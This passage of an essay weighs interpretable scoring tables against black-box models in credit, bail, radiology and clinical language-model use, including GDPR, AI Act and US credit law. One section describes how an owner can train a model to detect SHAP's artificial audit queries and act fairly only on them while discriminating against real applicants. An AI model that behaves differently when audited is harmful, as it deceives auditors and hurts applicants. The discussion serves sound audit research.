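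A rejected loan applicant may want to know how to get the loan next year. Rudin objects that a bank offering counterfactuals doesn't know which change would be easiest for her. She might qualify by reducing her debts by $5,000 and increasing her savings by half, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. Only she can judge which is easier, and she may misjudge it before she has tried.

With the table, she can compare the routes herself. Getting her debts below 40% of her income would raise her probability of repayment to 60%. Having one late payment instead of two would raise it to 57%. The table counts only the past year, so she could also pay on time and wait until the older late payment drops out. A program that treated late payments as unchangeable would never have suggested waiting. (Either way, the advice is only good while the bank keeps the same model.)

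Rudin also describes rule sets in which the reason for a decision is short even when the whole model is long. A lender might refuse anyone with a short credit history and one bad past account, OR at least four bad accounts, OR a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. There could be hundreds of such conditions, but the lender would need to show a refused applicant only one that she meets, since any one is enough for a refusal. This works well if she wants to contest the decision, but less well if she wants to change it. The lender should show her all the conditions she meets, because she may otherwise fix one and be refused for another that nobody told her about.

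### The loan officer

Suppose the loan officer learns that the applicant missed both payments while she was in hospital. He can see from the table that late payments took 1.2 points off her score and that the model has no term for illness. If he treats her as someone with no late payments, her score becomes 1.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2, or a 77% probability of repayment.

He could also rerun the opaque network with the late payments removed. But one of its hundreds of input variables, such as a gap in her salary, may already reflect the hospital stay, and he can't tell whether the network has allowed for it. Rudin makes this argument about judges, who must combine a COMPAS score with what they know about the case without knowing how much weight to give it. A SHAP score would not solve the problem, because the −0.8 for late payments in the earlier linear example compares the applicant with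 an average borrower, who has 0.4 late payments. Removing it would therefore not give her a clean record.

The table makes a sensible correction possible but doesn't ensure one. In the apartment experiment, people who saw a model's weights were worse at catching its mistakes. The bank should therefore record each time an officer overrules the table and check later whether those borrowers repaid.

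### The auditor and the developer

An auditor also has to find faults that nobody has complained about. She can look for them in the table before anyone is refused, but changing entries in the applications given to the network only tests for faults she has already thought of.

Feature attribution is unreliable when a bank has something to hide. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, note that a model's owner can make SHAP attribute a decision to harmless variables when it actually depends on a sensitive one. This works because SHAP queries the model with artificial records. The owner can train the model to recognise these records and treat them fairly while still discriminating against real applicants.

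Sengupta and colleagues want auditors to use evidence from inside the network instead. They propose that developers build models in separable parts and keep permanent logs linking each output to the circuits that produced it, so that certifiers and insurers could check them. Theirs is a position paper, and they report no such audit. They also concede that the methods need scarce experts, don't yet scale to the largest models and can produce "explanation theater", meaning convincing stories that fail under scrutiny. Such stories would be especially harmful in an audit, because people rely on audit reports without repeating the work. An auditor can use evidence from inside the network to decide what to test, but should base the report on the test results.

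A wrong explanation is less of a risk for developers, because they soon find out whether a repair works. If they think a feature for the word "portable" is distorting an X-ray network's predictions, they can switch it off and test the network at a second hospital. They then have to repeat all the earlier tests, since the same part of the network may have other functions. Once somebody has found the fault, they could also cover up the word in the training images and retrain, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Repairing a readable model is usually simpler, though retraining can bring a deleted effect back through correlated variables. Rudin adds that a developer who relies on a separate explanation model must troubleshoot two models instead of one.

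### Typing errors, responsibility and gaming

Some of Rudin's arguments would hold even if every explanation were true. The typing errors on COMPAS forms are one example. With 130 entries and a 1% error rate, the share of forms with at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a model with three entries has at least one error in its data is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A clerk's mistake can therefore lead to different bail decisions for two people with the same history.

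The comparison makes the short form look slightly better than it is, because one wrong entry out of three is more likely to matter than one out of 130. But even if every error on the short form changed the decision, the long form would still do worse unless fewer than one in 43 of its errors did. Strictly, this is an argument against long questionnaires, because a neural network with three inputs would have the same 3% and a readable sum of 130 items would have the same 73%. Readability helps afterwards, when a defendant who can see what went into his score notices a wrong entry.

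Rudin also objects that companies profit from a secret score without being responsible for individual predictions. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter. The predictions showed good air quality when other models showed dangerous air and people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

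Companies argue that people would game a published score. Rudin answers that people can game a well-designed score only by actually improving, so a borrower who raises her credit score also becomes a safer borrower. This is plausible when the score depends on debts, but less plausible when it depends on the age of a first account, since a student could open one and never use it. Rudin's answer works only for variables that cause the outcome, and she herself says that the variables in a predictive model need not do so. A bank could drop variables that are easy to fake, but its model might lose some accuracy.

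### Testing the two mandates

Rudin's stricter proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well, and her milder one would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Under the stricter rule, companies that sold a black box anyway could face something like a charge of false advertising. To replace developers' lost licence fees, she suggests paying them a lump sum and releasing their models to the public.

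Regulators would have to decide what "equally well" means. Suppose the bank tests its network and its table on 10,000 loans. The two models disagree about 1,000 loans, of which the network classifies 525 correctly and the table 475. The network's error rate is then half a percentage point lower. But if the two models were equally good, chance would often produce a gap that large. In 95% of such tests, the gap would be no more than about 0.6 points, or about 2 points with only 1,000 test loans. A bank that wanted to keep its network could insist that half a point is a real advantage, and a campaigner could use a small test to declare almost any two models equal. Regulators would therefore have to fix the acceptable margin and the size of the test beforehand, as they do in drug trials that compare a new treatment with an old one. They would also have to choose a measure, since refusing a good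 borrower and lending to a bad one are different mistakes.

A rule that allowed no margin would also have weakened over time. Foundation models now lead tabular-data benchmarks, so more companies could show a small advantage over any interpretable model.

"Interpretable" is no easier to define, because its meaning depends on the field and, as Sokol and Vogt point out, on the reader. If the law listed permitted types of model, a company could comply with an additive model of 400 terms. A better legal test would measure whether loan officers and applicants, given the model, can work out its decisions and notice planted errors. The law would also have to require publication. Otherwise a score like COMPAS, which is probably simple enough to read, might stay in use but remain secret.

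The strict mandate also depends on somebody finding the interpretable alternative. A company that doesn't look won't find one, and nobody can prove that none exists. The milder mandate requires the company to look, but the company has a strong incentive to do it badly. Rudin complains that researchers do the same when they tune rival methods carelessly to make their own look better. She expects fear of criticism to keep companies honest, but critics would need access to the same data to show that a better interpretable model was available.

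If no interpretable model can compete with a black box, the strict mandate would permit the black box without requiring any further safeguard. Many of the newest systems are in this position, since, as *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* puts it, nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. The mandate also doesn't cover cases where a readable model is slightly less accurate but people would still prefer it. Legislators would have to decide how much accuracy to give up in those cases so that people can see and challenge the rules.

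### What the law requires now

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to the solely automated decisions it covers. It allows exceptions, for example when the decision is necessary for a contract, but people can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2018 Rudin thought it was unclear whether this information had to be accurate or faithful to the model.

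The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered much of that question, in a ruling of 27 February 2025 on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated assessment. The court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but sending her the algorithm would not be. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that if the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the information to an authority or court, which then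 weighs the interests on both sides.

The ruling's words "actually applied" seem to rule out a surrogate that attributes a decision to a postcode the network never used. The explanation must therefore be faithful, though it may be partial. The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model, and a counterfactual tested on the network could qualify.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, even if a human makes the final decision. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might try to comply by saying that the network's score was 38% and the cut-off was 50%. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, asks for much more in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision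 making* (2026), including the specific data used and how they led to the result. It wants official guidelines to that effect because people can't complain about a breach they can't detect. It also notes that Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals.

The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU adopted an amendment, the AI Omnibus, which moved the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). But the amending text, reproduced on the website AI Act Documents, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. A bank could still argue that it has no high-risk system to explain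 until December 2027, because the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems in service before that date unless their design later changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. On that wording, Article 86 might never apply to the bank's current network.

American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official commentary, these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Lenders may choose the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. SHAP does the same calculation for an additive model with independent variables.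 In the earlier example, it would put late payments first (−0.8), debts second (−0.6) and the short credit history third (−0.2). But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so she may not learn how much debt to pay off even from a faithful notice.

In 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a circular that lenders can't use the complexity of their algorithms to excuse vague or inaccurate reasons. It added that lenders who use post-hoc methods must be able to check the accuracy of those methods, and that checking may be impossible for some models. Circulars are only guidance, and the bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular.

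| Law | Is an explanation due? | Must it be faithful? | Must the model be interpretable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes, about the data and principles applied | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for most uses in Annex III | Not expressly | No |
| US Regulation B | Yes, for credit refusals | Yes, about the factors that counted | No |

A lender with an opaque network can therefore comply with all three if it can show that the reasons it gives are true. A lender using the table would only have to read the reasons from it.

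Authorities can demand more than applicants can. Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office may order companies to explain the systems it supervises and give it access to them. It may also appoint outside experts to help.

### Is validated performance enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should care more about whether a system works than about whether anyone understands it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium treats bipolar disorder. Some treatments based on plausible theories, however, have turned out to be useless or harmful. London therefore thinks it would be a mistake to sacrifice diagnostic accuracy for an explanation. He wants developers to show that a system is reliable for a specific use, and hospitals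 to use it only for that.

This order of priorities is right in one sense, because a readable model needs validation as much as an opaque one does. The bank's table could be easy to follow and still wrong about who will repay.

The pneumonia networks would have passed validation on existing records, because those records contained the misleading pattern about asthma. People found the problem by reading a rule. A trial in which doctors followed the networks' advice could also have revealed it, but only after some patients had been harmed.

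The comparison with drugs also has limits. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, but an X-ray network's performance may depend on the scanner, the staff and the mix of patients. London could reply that hospitals should validate the network in each new setting, which is reasonable if they do.

His argument applies least well to lending. A patient mainly wants the right diagnosis, but a loan applicant is also entitled to know whether the bank treated her lawfully. A network could predict repayment very well while relying on a forbidden characteristic, and testing its accuracy would not reveal the violation.

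### The credit refusal

Credit is the clearest case for an interpretable model. The data are mostly structured, refused applicants need reasons they can use, and nobody will discover a wrongful refusal because the loan is never made. The bank should decide in advance how much worse an interpretable scoring table may perform than the best available neural network, then test both on loans made after the training period. If the table falls within that margin, the bank should use it to make lending decisions.

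The choice is harder if the network is clearly more accurate. In the earlier illustration, the more accurate model made about 170 fewer mistakes in 10,000 applications. If half of those mistakes were wrongful refusals, choosing the interpretable model would deny loans to about 85 people who would have repaid them, so that every applicant could have a decision they can understand.

The bank could reduce this drawback by using the network only in applicants' favour. The table would decide first, and the network would then flag refused applicants it would have approved, so that a loan officer could review their files. Rudin assumes that a lender has to justify refusals but not approvals, and every refusal would still have a readable reason. The arrangement isn't perfectly fair, because the network would deny some refused applicants a second look for reasons nobody could give them. The bank would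 have to check whether the network flagged some groups more often than others, and offer a second look to anyone who asked.

### The radiology reader

How much explanation a network needs depends largely on how its output is used. Suppose a network marks a suspicious patch on a chest X-ray and a radiologist then examines the whole image. She mainly needs to know where to look, and a saliency map can help with that even though it can't show why the network marked the patch. If she disagrees with the mark, she can rely on her own reading or order another test. Validation matters more than explanation here, and it should cover the radiologist and the network together, because she may stop looking carefully at images without a mark.

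If the hospital uses the same network to set aside "normal" X-rays that no doctor will read, a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months. The hospital then needs separate results for each type of scanner and group of patients, and radiologists should regularly read a random sample of the images set aside. Developers should also search the network's internals for shortcuts, such as relying on the word "portable", and test any they find on new images. A classifier based on named signs would make each positive result easier to check, but it would help less with missed cases, because if it misses a sign, doctors have nothing to check. If such a classifier performed as well as the network, the hospital should prefer it.

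A patient has fewer rights to an explanation here than a loan applicant does. Article 86 of the AI Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and the Act generally classifies medical devices as high-risk through Annex I instead. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't normally apply if a radiologist actually makes the decision. The patient depends on the hospital and on the regulators who approve the device.

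### The language model that advises clinicians

A doctor might give a language model a patient's notes and ask which treatment to consider. No rule list or additive model can do this job, so Rudin's strict mandate would not restrict the language model. The model can explain its advice fluently, but that explanation may have little to do with how it reached the advice. A link to a clinical guideline is more useful, because the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the recommendation for this patient. If it does, she has a reason to accept the advice even though she doesn't know how the model produced it.

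London's standard is hard to meet here as well. If testers put 500 questions to the model and find no seriously harmful answers, the true rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 0.6%. In a hospital that asked 10,000 questions a month, that would be about 60 such answers a month. This estimate holds only if doctors' questions resemble the test questions and the company doesn't change the model.

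*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* proposes using the language model only to extract facts from the text and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities. Experts would decide in advance which variables to include and how they affect each other. If the extracted facts contradicted each other, the network would send a targeted question back to the language model. Someone who disputed the outcome could point to a particular variable or link. The paper illustrates the design with a decision about welfare benefits but doesn't test it, and it describes the step from language to variables as unsolved.

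A hospital could choose drug doses more simply by having a language model find the patient's age, weight, kidney function and current medicines in the notes, then calculating the dose with a published formula. The doctor could check the few extracted values against the notes in a minute. The danger is that the model extracts a plausible but wrong value, such as last year's kidney result instead of this week's, which a check for contradictions would not catch. The display should therefore show each value with its date and the sentence it came from.

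This only works when experts can write down the rule. If the doctor asks what might be causing an unusual combination of symptoms, no formula applies. Models with a layer of readable concepts, such as Guide Labs', might eventually show her more of the basis for an answer, but she would still have to check the answer against the patient. For such questions, the hospital should treat the model as a source of suggestions, and the doctor should confirm any suggestion with an examination, a test or a colleague before acting on it.
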